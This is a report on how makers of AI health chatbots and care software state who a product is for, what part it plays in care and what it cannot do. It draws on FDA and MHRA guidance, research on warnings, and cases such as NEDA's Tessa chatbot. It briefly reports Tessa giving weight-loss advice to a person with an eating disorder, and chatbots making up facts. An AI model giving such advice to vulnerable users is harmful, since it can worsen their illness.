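# Telling users who an AI care system is for, what part it plays in treatment and what it cannot do

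## What an intended-use statement contains

An AI care system is software that uses artificial intelligence to give patients or clinicians health advice, assessment, treatment or support. Examples include phone chatbots that teach exercises for depression and anxiety, programs that look for disease in eye scans, and general-purpose assistants when people ask them about symptoms. Many of these systems respond to anyone who opens them. A chatbot that its makers tested only on adults with mild symptoms may also reply to a fifteen-year-old in crisis, and the reply may not show that the chatbot wasn't tested on such users.

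In an intended-use statement, a maker tells users who a system is for, what part it plays in care and what it cannot do. In *Device Labeling Guidance #G91-1 (Blue Book Memo)* (1991), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined most of the terms that makers of AI care systems now use. Its British counterpart, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applied similar ideas to software in *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023).

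### Population, role and limits

The intended population is the group of patients for whom the maker offers the system. Under the FDA memo, it is the group in which valid scientific evidence has shown worthwhile results without unreasonable risk, so naming a group amounts to claiming that such evidence exists. The MHRA gives the example of an imaginary program that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In the first draft, the maker writes that the program monitors "patients with diabetes". But the maker trained it only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes, so the MHRA narrows the statement to adults in that age range with confirmed type 2 diabetes, and to the earliest stage of retinopathy. The MHRA also names the user, a trained optometrist. The maker has to describe both the patient and the user here because they are different people. The user of a chatbot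 downloaded at home is usually also the patient.

A system's role in treatment may be to inform a patient, support a clinician's decision, supplement treatment or act alone. Changing that role can matter as much as changing the software. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot that a clinician would prescribe to adults with major depressive disorder who were not in therapy. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that officials then asked about selling it without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression on its own, and extending its use to several conditions related to sadness. Committee members were more comfortable with such a device for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression. They also wanted the product to include a way to confirm that the patient had been diagnosed with a depressive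 disorder.

The rest of the statement covers the system's limitations: tasks it cannot perform, groups in which nobody has tested it, and errors it is known to make. Performance figures also belong in this part. The MHRA's model statement for the eye program gives a sensitivity of at least 97% and a specificity of at least 88%, which means the program detects at least 97 of every 100 patients who have the disease and correctly clears at least 88 of every 100 who do not.

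### Terms that are easy to confuse

In US device law, intended use is the purpose for which the maker offers a product. European and British law uses the term "intended purpose", and the MHRA treats the two terms as interchangeable. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators align their rules, uses both terms together in the section on the intended-use statement in its medical software guidance, IMDRF (2025). The FDA memo defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the labelling. Advertising, spoken remarks and the way they distribute the product can all be evidence of that intent, so the maker's own wording does not settle what the intended use is.

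Indications for use are narrower than intended use. A regulation quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells defines them as a general description of the disease or condition the device will address, including the patient population. The Digital Medicine Society's *Quick Guide on Intended Use and Indication for Use* describes intended use as the general purpose, which includes the indications. For the FDA committee's hypothetical chatbot, the intended use is to deliver therapy through conversation, and the indication is major depressive disorder in patients aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. In Britain, the MHRA uses "indications" only for the clinical condition and lists the population separately.

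A contraindication is a condition or circumstance in which a person should not use the product because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Regulators disagree on what counts as one. The FDA memo allows only known hazards, not theoretical ones. If a maker lacks data on a group, the memo prescribes a statement under "Precautions" that "safety and effectiveness in" that group "have not been established." The MHRA is stricter with its eye program, and wants the maker to list type 1 diabetes as a contraindication because the training data did not include people with that condition. A patient could fairly take the American wording to mean that they should ask their doctor, and the British wording to mean that they should not use the product.

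An intended-use statement is one part of a product's labelling, which is all the written material that accompanies the product. For software, labelling includes instructions and screens as well as any packaging.

A disclaimer states that the system is not a clinician or that its output does not replace professional advice. Referral advice suggests seeing a professional, and it can appear in every reply without conveying anything about the system's own limits. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* describes workshops in Latin America where people tried out health chatbots. It reports that participants in Argentina saw every response end with a suggestion to consult a doctor, and also found the chatbot's medical guardrails easy to break. Advice to consult a doctor may be sound, but a user can't tell from it whether the chatbot suits a person of their age or with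 their illness.

### How people misuse a system

Misuse takes three forms: the wrong person uses the system, someone gives it the wrong role, or someone trusts its output too far.

A chatbot called Tessa illustrates the first two. Researchers designed it to help prevent eating disorders, but in 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) promoted it as "a meaningful prevention resource" for people already struggling with one, according to Michigan Public (2023). Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried it and received weight-loss advice. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, even though it sounds harmless to most people, according to WYSU (2023), which carried the same NPR story. Maxwell was the wrong user for a prevention tool, and NEDA's promotion invited people like her to use it. A better intended-use statement would not have fixed everything,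 because the weight-loss advice came from AI features added after the original design. NEDA disabled Tessa on May 30, 2023.

Callers could also have expected Tessa to do the work of a trained listener, because NEDA introduced it while closing a helpline. Six paid employees and about 200 volunteers had dealt with nearly 70,000 people on that helpline in the previous year. Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa had a limited set of responses that taught strategies for avoiding eating disorders. Impact Ethics' *Chatbots and Us* (2023) uses "therapeutic misconception" for a related confusion, in which users of therapy chatbots mistake the nature of the algorithm's responses.

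Over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, or when the system was not meant for that decision. It can happen even when the right professional uses the system on the right patient. The MHRA's eye program may miss up to three of every 100 patients who have the disease, so an optometrist who sends people home on a clear result alone will sometimes send home someone who has it. Relying on the program's alarms also calls for caution. If 10 of every 100 people examined have early retinopathy, then at the stated minimum performance the program flags about 10 of them correctly and about 11 healthy people wrongly. Slightly more than half of its alarms are therefore false, which few readers would guess from "97% sensitivity".

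### Luxton's proposal

The idea of applying this kind of disclosure to software that stands in for a human carer is usually traced to David Luxton, of the psychiatry department at the University of Washington. His paper "Recommendations for the ethical use and design of artificial intelligent care providers" appeared in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* in 2014, long before chatbots built on large language models. He later cited it for the points that professional ethics codes needed revising to cover such systems and that some patients, such as those with significant psychotic symptoms or cognitive deficits, may be unsuitable users.

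In the follow-up, *Ethical implications of conversational agents in global public health*, Luxton (2020) explicitly says that designers and operators of a conversational agent should disclose its limitations and intended use, and should screen people for suitability before giving them access. Users also need enough information about "scope of use, risks, limits and expectations". His reason was that most companies marketed health chatbots to the public as sources of information or training, not as replacements for professionals, so duties that bind a human therapist, such as the duty to warn, went unheeded.

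Screening went further than disclosure because it did not leave users to judge whether the system suited them. *Toward Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Long-Term Care*, a review of work on AI for older adults, found 15 papers with recommendations on helping users understand and consent to the technology. One of them advised against wording "that implies the technology does more than it actually does."

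### A worked example: a chatbot for mild low mood

A chatbot might teach mood exercises to adults with mild low mood who are also seeing a therapist. Its maker could print one line under the chat window, "Not medical advice," or write the following:

| Element | Wording for patients | Misuse it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Age range | For adults aged 22 to 65. | Wrong user |
| Severity | For mild low mood. You feel down on some days but still manage work, meals and sleep. | Wrong user |
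| Excluded conditions | Do not use it if you hear or see things that others do not, if you have ever had a manic episode, or if memory problems make conversations hard to follow. | Wrong user |
| Role beside a therapist | It gives you exercises to practise between sessions. It is a computer program and not a therapist. It cannot diagnose you or change your medicines. | Wrong role |
| Untested groups | We have not tested it with pregnant women, new mothers or people who drink heavily. Ask your therapist first. | Wrong user; over-reliance |
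| Known failures | It sometimes makes up facts. It can miss signs that you are getting worse. Check anything it tells you about medicines with a doctor or pharmacist. | Over-reliance |
| Time limit | If you feel no better after six weeks, or worse at any time, stop and tell your therapist. | Wrong role; over-reliance |
| Crisis | If you might hurt yourself, call your local emergency number or a crisis line now. Nobody at our company reads your messages as you write them. | Wrong role |

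The wording is invented, but most of the elements have a precedent. The FDA committee discussed labelling that would cover intended use, specific indications, limitations, crisis information and warnings against overuse, and it agreed that users should be told clearly that the system is not a human therapist. Its list of probable risks included made-up output and missed therapeutic cues, which are listed here as known failures. The lower age limit follows the same meeting, where officials counted everyone aged 21 and under as a child or adolescent. Two of the exclusions reflect Luxton's concern about psychosis and cognitive deficits.

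"Not medical advice" rules out one role for the chatbot without explaining what its role is. A teenager, a woman with severe depression and a man having a psychotic episode could all read the line and find no reason to stop using the chatbot. It also contains no warning about errors and no number to call. If the maker of a medical device doesn't specify the intended population, the MHRA assumes it is the largest it could be, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The maker must then show that the device is safe and effective for all of those people.

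A maker that prints only a bare disclaimer may be hoping to stay outside device law. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants at a February 2026 workshop on language-model products doubted this would work. They felt that a product's actual function and risks should decide, though their views are not official policy. They also thought a product's role could depend on who uses it. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinarily a lifestyle tip, but they thought it could count as medical advice for a patient on obesity medication. They suggested that makers of non-medical products voluntarily publish either an intended purpose statement or a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device, neither of which the MHRA would enforce.

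### Writing for clinicians and for patients

A clinician needs the same content in a form that helps them make decisions about a patient. The FDA memo requires the labelling of prescription devices to set out indications, hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions in enough detail for a licensed practitioner to use the device safely. It lets makers leave some information out of the dispensing package if practitioners commonly know it. For the low-mood chatbot, the clinician's version could replace "you feel down on some days" with a score of 5 to 9 on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. It could replace "it can miss signs that you are getting worse" with the miss rate from the maker's tests and a description of the patients tested.

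FDA's *Guidance on Medical Device Patient Labeling* (2001) asks for text at or below an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13- or 14-year-old. Plain words can shift the meaning, so the patient version must preserve the intent of the professional labelling and add no new claims. Patients should learn which people and situations the device does not suit and what part it plays in their care. Readability formulas are a weak check on such text because shortening words and sentences can improve the score without making the text easier to understand, a point the guidance takes from the reading expert George Klare. The FDA therefore tells makers to test the text on a sample of likely users, which it considers the only way to know whether people can understand it.

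## How a statement could prevent misuse, and where it can fail

Suppose a woman with severe depression downloads the low-mood chatbot from the worked example. The words "for mild low mood" protect her only if she sees them, understands what "mild" means, recognises that her depression is worse, and closes the app or calls her doctor. Psychologists studied this sequence long before chatbots, in research on warnings about machinery, medicines, alcohol and nuclear accidents.

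### From noticing to acting

One of the original models of how warnings work is the communication–human information processing model, or C-HIP, which Michael Wogalter and colleagues published in 1999. In this model, a warning passes from its source, through a channel such as a label, to the person who receives it. That person must then switch attention to the warning, keep it there long enough to take in the information, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001). If the warning fails at one stage, it may never reach the next.

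Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, describe a similar sequence for people living near a nuclear power plant. They hear the warning, understand it, believe it, personalise it (work out what the risk means for them), decide what to do and do it. Personalising matters a great deal for an intended-use statement, because much of the statement is about who should and should not use the product. The two models reduce to four steps here: the user notices the statement, understands it, judges that it applies to them, and changes what they do.

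Whether users notice a statement depends heavily on where it appears. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) advises putting a warning close to the hazard in time and space, and cites an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were working with. For a chatbot, the hazard arises when someone types in a symptom, which may be weeks after they scrolled past the description in the app store. People are also more likely to notice and comply with a warning if they have to handle it before they can use the product. An app could copy this by making users choose their age group before the first conversation.

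To make a warning easy to understand, Wogalter and colleagues recommend four components: a signal word such as "Warning", the hazard, its consequences, and what to do about it. Explicit wording works better, so "Severe lung injury can result" is preferable to "You could be injured". "Not medical advice" has none of the four components. Mileti and Peek add that instructions need detail, because some people told to evacuate may go no further than the front yard. "Seek professional help" also lacks detail if the reader does not know which professional to call.

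People pay more attention to warnings that concern them. Heavy drinkers, young men and women of childbearing age were more likely than others to notice warning labels on alcohol, according to the studies that Wogalter and colleagues reviewed. A warning that included a participant's own name also led to higher compliance. Both findings are reasons to name the groups for whom a product is unsuitable. But some of the people whom a mental health product excludes, such as someone in a manic episode, may find it hard to recognise themselves in the description.

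The last step places a burden on the user. Visual Expert, a consultancy's website, calls the effect of this burden on compliance one of the few solid findings in the warning literature. It also points out that people in experiments bear no such burden when they say they would comply. A person who stops using a free chatbot at two in the morning may have no other help until a clinic opens, or for months if there is a waiting list.

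### An invented calculation

The figures below are invented. They follow 1,000 unsuitable users of a chatbot through the four steps.

| Step | Share who pass | Users remaining | Number who would stop if this share rose by 10 points | Number who would stop if everyone passed this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the statement | 60% | 600 | 172 | 245 |
| Understand it | 70% | 420 | 168 | 210 |
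| Apply it to themselves | 70% | 294 | 168 | 210 |
| Stop using the chatbot | 50% | 147 | 176 | 294 |

In this example, 147 of 1,000 people stop (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5) and 853 continue, although at least half of those who reach each step pass it. Because the shares multiply, raising one by ten percentage points adds most to the number who stop if that share is the lowest, which here is the last step. This is easy to miss because more people are lost at the first step, noticing the statement (400), than at the last, stopping (147). If every user noticed the statement, 245 would stop, compared with 294 if everyone who applied it to themselves acted on it.

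A maker should therefore put effort into making it easier to stop, for example with a list of local clinics or a button that calls a helpline. It might still start by getting more people to notice the statement, because enlarging the type is easier than finding someone a therapist. The table probably overstates the benefit of that option, because people who notice a statement only after it is enlarged may be less inclined to follow it than those who looked for it.

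Improving every step also has limits. If 80% of people passed each one, about 410 out of 1,000 would stop and 590 would carry on. This supports Luxton's proposal to screen users, although screening depends on honest answers.

### Habituation

The shares in the table would change over time, because people respond less to a stimulus the more often they meet it, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain habituation as an effect of memory, in which the brain compares each new warning with a stored model of earlier ones and gives it less attention if the two match. Using brain scans and eye tracking, they found that attention to computer security warnings fell over a five-day week and recovered only partly between days.

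They also measured behaviour by having students install and rank three phone apps from a specially built app store every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had made them pass a quiz on the list. Among the 102 students analysed, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. For those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell from 87% to 76%.

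The quiz makes it unlikely that the decline occurred because students failed to understand the warnings. They saw about five permission warnings a day, and a chatbot that prints a notice under every reply can exceed that in one conversation. A threat to someone's health might hold their attention longer than a threat to their photos, but there would probably still be a decline.

Mileti and Peek conclude almost the opposite about emergencies, where frequent repetition helps people hear, understand and believe a warning. The difference may be that people in an emergency look for news and expect that the next bulletin may contain some, whereas a fixed line under a chat window contains nothing new after the first reading.

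*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that respondents disliked vague warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred specific advice such as "double-check for accuracy". Most respondents already used AI regularly, and newcomers may need more reminders. *Safety Nudges* (2026) recommends that AI products cut redundant warnings and prioritize concerns with serious consequences. A health chatbot could show the full statement once, before the first conversation, and later show only the line relevant to what the user has just typed.

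### Therapeutic misconception

Repetition is not the only thing that weakens a statement. A user can read it, understand it, and gradually come to believe something else.

The term "therapeutic misconception" comes from research ethics, where it describes patients in clinical trials who assume their treatment was chosen to suit them, when the trial's purpose is to produce knowledge. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023) applies the term to people who mistake a support tool for treatment, overestimating what a chatbot can do for them and underestimating its limits.

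Their example is an invented patient called Jane, who has lost her job and can no longer afford weekly therapy. Her therapist recommends a chatbot for $10 a month and explains that it will track her mood and help with the therapy plan. Jane improves, and tells the chatbot things she never told the therapist. Months later she has suicidal thoughts. The chatbot offers exercises and helpline numbers and alerts the therapist, as it was designed to. Jane is disappointed that it could not treat her. The therapist had described its role correctly at the start, but months of helpful conversation had changed Jane's idea of that role.

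The case shows how therapeutic misconception could arise, but not how often it does. A few students in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists* (2026) did believe that AI could offer therapy comparable to a professional's because it could "generate more suitable advice". However, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found only two articles that mentioned therapeutic misconception.

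A product's name, advertising and manner can all encourage the mistake. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon examined Woebot, a mental health chatbot whose website said that it should "not replace clinical care", but also that traditional care "is not always there when it's needed". Woebot used phrases such as "I'm really proud of you", and some users felt that it was a real person who cared about them, even though it reminded them that it was not. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* (2025) describes a chatbot called "Therapist • Psychologist CBT Therapy (nonmedical)". CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard talking treatment. None of the chatbots in that study claimed to provide actual therapy, so this product's name conflicted with its stated role.

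Some of what such users believe is true. A chatbot may teach real exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and some people feel better for doing them. The dangerous errors are narrower, such as believing that someone is watching for a crisis or that a doctor's duty of confidentiality covers the conversation. Telling users "I am not a human" corrects neither error. A person can know they are talking to a machine and still expect it to alert someone in a crisis.

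Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon recommend honest marketing and regular reminders. *Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026), a follow-up prompted by seven lawsuits against OpenAI whose allegations no court had yet ruled on, goes further. It proposes restricting words such as "coach" and "confidant", requiring a permanent visible disclaimer, and having the chatbot interrupt the user's sense of a relationship during high-risk conversations. Research on habituation suggests that users are likely to tune out the permanent disclaimer. The interruption is more promising because it is rare and comes when it matters, but the software has to recognise a high-risk conversation.

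### Disclaimers as signs of honesty

A warning might even increase trust. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, ran four studies of advertisements that mentioned side effects. According to Scientific American's summary, people who saw the warnings were at first less likely to buy the products, but later more likely to buy them than people who had seen no warning. The researchers argue that people think about distant things in more general terms, so over time the side effects fade from mind while the impression of a trustworthy message remains.

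A chatbot user might likewise remember that the maker was frank but forget which errors it admitted to. Evidence for this in AI products is weak. Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people for *The Transparency Trap* and reports that some took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. But participants also said that a disclaimer had moderately influenced them when the text had none, which casts doubt on the ratings. If the effect is real, it should be more likely with a general admission of fallibility than with an instruction such as "do not use this if you are under 22", because the reader can act on the instruction at once.

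### Gerke on apps that "do not diagnose"

The legal scholar Sara Gerke has examined a version of this problem in apps that people use to diagnose themselves. Her examples include Apple's electrocardiogram app, which records the heart's rhythm through a watch; AI Dermatologist, a skin scanner; and Ada, which suggests possible causes of symptoms that users report. Their makers present them all as sources of information. Ada's listing in app stores includes a warning that it "cannot give you a medical diagnosis", and the US regulation that covers Apple's app states that it is not intended to provide one. Yet in Apple's own clinical study, the app detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, with 98.3% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity.

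Gerke cites a survey in which 84.1% of respondents regarded AI symptom checkers as diagnostic tools. About a third used them to decide whether to seek care, and 15.8% used them to get medical advice without seeing a doctor. She thinks the labelling is probably not misleading in the legal sense, because the makers state the intended use clearly, but many users may never read it. She imagines a woman who scans a mole with an app that misses a melanoma and gives her a reassuring result. The woman stays away from the doctor because she believes she has had a diagnosis.

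Gerke wants the FDA to develop labelling standards for AI devices, including those sold directly to consumers. Labels would explain in plain language:

- what the app is for and when to see a doctor
- what type of AI it uses, and whether it keeps learning from new data
- how bias could affect its results, for example if the developers trained it mostly on images of white skin
- how often it gives false alarms and false reassurance, and why repeated use produces more false alarms

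If an app wrongly flagged 5% of harmless moles, and its errors were independent, a person who scanned ten harmless moles would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

She also suggests public education, tests of whether users understand when to seek help, and eye-catching designs such as pop-up notices or panels modelled on nutrition labels. She argues that doctors should prescribe some of the riskier apps so that they can explain the limits in person. In the long run, she would consider a new federal body to coordinate oversight of health apps.

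Better design would help people who never see the label. It would do less about another likely cause of the misunderstanding, which is that these apps take in symptoms and return a list of diseases, and most people would call that diagnosis. The survey cannot separate the two causes because it does not compare users who had read the labelling with users who had not. A warning such as "This app misses some melanomas, so show a doctor any mole that changes" would probably serve the woman in Gerke's example better than "not a diagnostic tool". Describing the type of AI seems the least useful of Gerke's proposals for patients, because it does not help them decide whether to rely on a result.

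### Whether disclaimers mainly protect the maker

A sceptic could object that companies write disclaimers to protect themselves legally rather than to inform users. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) acknowledges that medical disclaimers may be necessary to protect AI companies from liability. It found that whether they appeared depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the health complaint, and describes such inconsistent use as unlikely to benefit users.

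The usual reply is that protecting the maker and protecting the user need not conflict. In US law, an injured person can sue a manufacturer for failing to warn adequately about a product's risks, so a company that wants protection has a reason to warn people properly. This is a fair answer about whether companies will include warnings, but a less convincing one about how they will word them. A company worried about lawsuits may prefer a sentence that covers every user and use, such as "not medical advice", whereas a patient needs to know which users and uses are the problem.

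A statement can also shift blame onto the person it failed to reach. In most US states, a court can reduce an injured person's compensation if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. In the invented calculation, the maker could point to its statement in all 853 cases where an unsuitable user carried on, including the 400 who never saw it. A statement's value to users therefore has to be judged by what they do after seeing it. Wogalter and colleagues also consider actual compliance the ideal measure, and note that very few warnings in everyday use have been tested this way.

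### Whether heavy warnings drive away people who would benefit

Stronger warnings can also deter people whom the chatbot would help. Suppose that the 1,000 unsuitable users share the chatbot with 4,000 suitable ones, and that alarming language puts off 5% of the suitable users. The warning then turns away 200 suitable users while stopping 147 unsuitable ones. It does more good than harm only if the average harm prevented is more than about 1.4 times the average benefit lost. That could easily be true for people at risk of suicide, but may not be for someone whose low mood is slightly worse than "mild". Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon also recognise that where therapists are scarce, giving up the chatbot may mean going without care.

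However, disclaimers may be too weak to frighten many people. *But it sounded confident* (2026) found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's stated willingness to get a second opinion.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant suggests that how a warning is written matters as much as its strength. According to research that Mileti and Peek review, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of those who left gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason. Mileti and Peek advise telling people who are not in danger that they are safe, and explaining why. The low-mood chatbot's statement could likewise reassure the people the chatbot suits, and give everyone else the number of a clinic or helpline next to the instruction to stop.

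## What United States device regulation requires

United States federal law does not require every health chatbot to carry an intended-use statement, though some states have their own rules. A maker has duties to the FDA only if its software is a medical device, which depends on what the maker intends people to use it for. The wording of an intended-use statement can therefore bring a product under the FDA's rules or help keep it out.

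### How intended use makes software a device

The think tank Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that AI counts as a medical device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Software that schedules appointments or handles bills usually falls outside the definition. Because the classification depends on intended use, the same language model could power both a medical device and a recipe assistant.

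Officials can use a product's design as evidence of the maker's intent, along with the maker's claims and how the product is distributed. The maker's knowledge of how people use the product counts for less. If doctors use an authorised device for something new, the maker's knowledge of that use does not by itself give the device a new intended use. That rule does not settle the case of a consumer chatbot whose maker knows that many people ask it about symptoms.

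The low-mood chatbot from the worked example could have a different regulatory status depending on what its maker said about it and what the maker built. The statuses below are illustrations, not FDA decisions.

| What the maker says or builds | Likely status | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Exercises to help you relax and sleep better" | General wellness product | No FDA review before sale |
| "Exercises for adults with depression, to use between therapy sessions" | Medical device | The maker needs evidence for those adults and that role |
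| "Treats major depression without a therapist" | Medical device with a higher risk | The maker needs stronger evidence, because no clinician is there to catch errors |
| "For relaxation only", but the chatbot scores a depression questionnaire and names a likely diagnosis | Probably a medical device | The design contradicts the claim |

Intended use also affects how much evidence a maker needs. The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Many makers of moderate-risk devices reach the market by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. An AI device can qualify even if the older device contains no AI, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), but the two must have the same intended use, and the new one must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If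 a maker adds a bolder claim, there may be no older device with the same intended use.

The maker then has to validate the device for that intended use. Even if the chatbot did well in tests on adults with mild symptoms, those results would not support a claim about teenagers.

### What the 2025 draft guidance asks makers to disclose

The FDA issued that guidance for comment in January 2025, and the text on its website still carries the heading "Draft – Not for Implementation". Even a final version would not bind makers, because the FDA uses "should" in guidance for recommendations, not requirements. The binding rule, which is older and much shorter, requires labelling to give directions that let a layperson, or a licensed practitioner for a prescription device, use the product safely and for its intended purposes.

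To meet that rule, the FDA suggests that the labelling of an AI device cover:

- the fact that the device uses AI, and how the AI helps to achieve the intended use
- what data go in, and what the user must do to prepare them
- what the output means and how to use it
- how much of the task the device automates
- which data the maker used to develop and test the model
- how well the device performs, including in subgroups such as age, sex and disease severity
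- all known limitations

The maker should also give the agency a fuller account of the device's role, covering the intended users and their training, the setting, the circumstances that lead someone to use the device, and how much it automates compared with current care. For the low-mood chatbot, the maker would explain which parts of a therapist's work the chatbot takes on and which it leaves to the therapist.

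The advice on limitations covers more than formal warnings. For example, a model's training set may have included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. That may not justify a contraindication, but a doctor would want to know it when the model suggests that diagnosis.

Patients count as users if they operate the device, interpret its result or make decisions from it. The FDA wants makers to give these patients suitable material on the device's indication, intended use, risks and limitations. A maker that provides no such material should explain how patients will decide whether to use the device. This comes close to asking for evidence of self-selection, which researchers can test directly. Telling patients that a device uses AI, or what type of AI it uses, as Gerke proposes, gives them little help in deciding whether to use it.

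### Interface advice and the model card

In Appendix B of the draft, the FDA advises makers to work out who needs each fact, when they need it and what else they may be doing at that moment. Makers can then put the fact in an alert, a report or the display itself, as well as in the manual. Research on warnings also favours placing a warning close to the hazard. When a user types the name of a medicine, the low-mood chatbot could explain that it makes mistakes about medicines.

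According to the same appendix, telling users about a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control". If a chatbot often missed suicidal thoughts in teenagers, telling users this would not make it safe for them. The maker would have to fix the fault or keep teenagers from using it.

The FDA also mentions research in which transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and other research in which model cards increased trust and understanding. Better understanding is a good result, but willingness and trust are less helpful measures because an intended-use statement should make some readers less willing to use the product.

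Appendix D offers a better test. A maker that relies on information to control a risk should show that users can find and apply that information. For a complicated device, the FDA suggests a clinical study that records how users interpret the output and what they do next. Such a study would cover all four steps from noticing to acting, but the draft recommends this kind of evaluation only when the maker chooses to rely on information to control a risk.

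Appendix E gives an example of a model card, a short structured document about a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The card lists the device's name and version, followed by its intended users, intended use and indications, including the target patients and setting. It also specifies whether the device supports or automates a decision, and whether a healthcare provider should supervise. Later parts cover accuracy, known failures, poorly represented groups, risks and development data.

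A card like this would contain nearly everything in a good intended-use statement, and much that a patient does not need, such as the computing resources required. The FDA does not require model cards or prescribe a format. It recommends digital cards with sections that readers can expand, because research found them easier to understand. But readers might not open the section on limitations, so the most important exclusions should stay visible.

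### Software that Congress and the FDA leave out

In 2016 Congress removed some software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers clinical decision support, which helps a health professional make decisions about a patient. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as eye scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
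- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The British regulator's hypothetical eye program would fail the condition about images. The low-mood chatbot would fail the condition about professionals, because it advises patients. A program that suggests antibiotics to a doctor from a patient's records might meet all four conditions.

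In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* and relaxed one part of this test. The agency previously expected such software to offer a choice of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when software gives a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

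The FDA recommends telling professionals the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, how it reaches its recommendations, and its limits, so that they can review the recommendations independently. A good explanation therefore helps the maker stay outside device regulation. However, a doctor with ten minutes per patient may accept the software's answer without reading the basis for it, even if the explanation would allow the doctor to check it.

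Consumer products more often rely on the policy for general wellness products, which the FDA also revised in January 2026. It covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle, for example by helping people relax or sleep. It does not cover products marketed as treatments for an anxiety disorder. The revision allows more wearable sensors to qualify. For example, a non-invasive device that estimates blood pressure can now qualify if the maker offers the readings only for wellness and not to guide treatment. According to a lawyer interviewed by the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA has loosened the wellness exemption but not changed how it regulates software that counts as a device.

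### When "not for diagnosis" keeps a product out

A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" helps a maker because claims are evidence of a product's intended use. If, for example, the advertising, instructions and output all concern sleep habits, they are consistent with the disclaimer, and the FDA has little reason to see a medical purpose.

A disclaimer fails when the rest of the product contradicts it. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP considered it a wellness feature, but the FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that a disclaimer did not change this. Six months later, the FDA's revised wellness policy covered some blood pressure features. The effect of a disclaimer can therefore change with the agency's policy,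 even when the wording and the product stay the same.

A chatbot's conversations may contradict its maker's disclaimer. A maker could label a program "for entertainment only" and still build it to ask about symptoms, score the answers and recommend a dose. Advertising the program as a therapist would weaken the disclaimer further.

Many products remain outside FDA regulation. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently regulate general commercial chatbots. It also reports that Dexcom, a diabetes technology company, added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024. The feature gives wellness recommendations based on the user's own data, and Dexcom said it needed no FDA submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, the lawyer who commented on the wellness exemption, described most generative AI tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

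This gives developers an incentive to be vague. The detailed statement for the low-mood chatbot would help users, but it makes the product look more like a treatment. A competitor that sells a vaguer product labeled "not medical advice" tells users less and may find it easier to stay outside device regulation.

### Generative AI and the advisory meetings

A fixed claim is especially hard to match with software that can respond on any topic. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), written before an advisory committee meeting on November 20 and 21, 2024, explains that if a maker does not control the range of a model's output well enough, officials may struggle to confirm the limits of the device's intended use. They may then be unable to judge its risk or determine which requirements apply.

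A chatbot intended only for breathing exercises might answer a question about lithium. The intended-use statement would still describe the maker's plan accurately, but it would no longer cover everything the product does.

At the meeting, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo said that output that seems more human gives users an impression of real intelligence, whether or not there is any. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) also reported that panel members disagreed about who should be responsible for these devices. Some thought it might be the manufacturers or the health systems that deploy them, and some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

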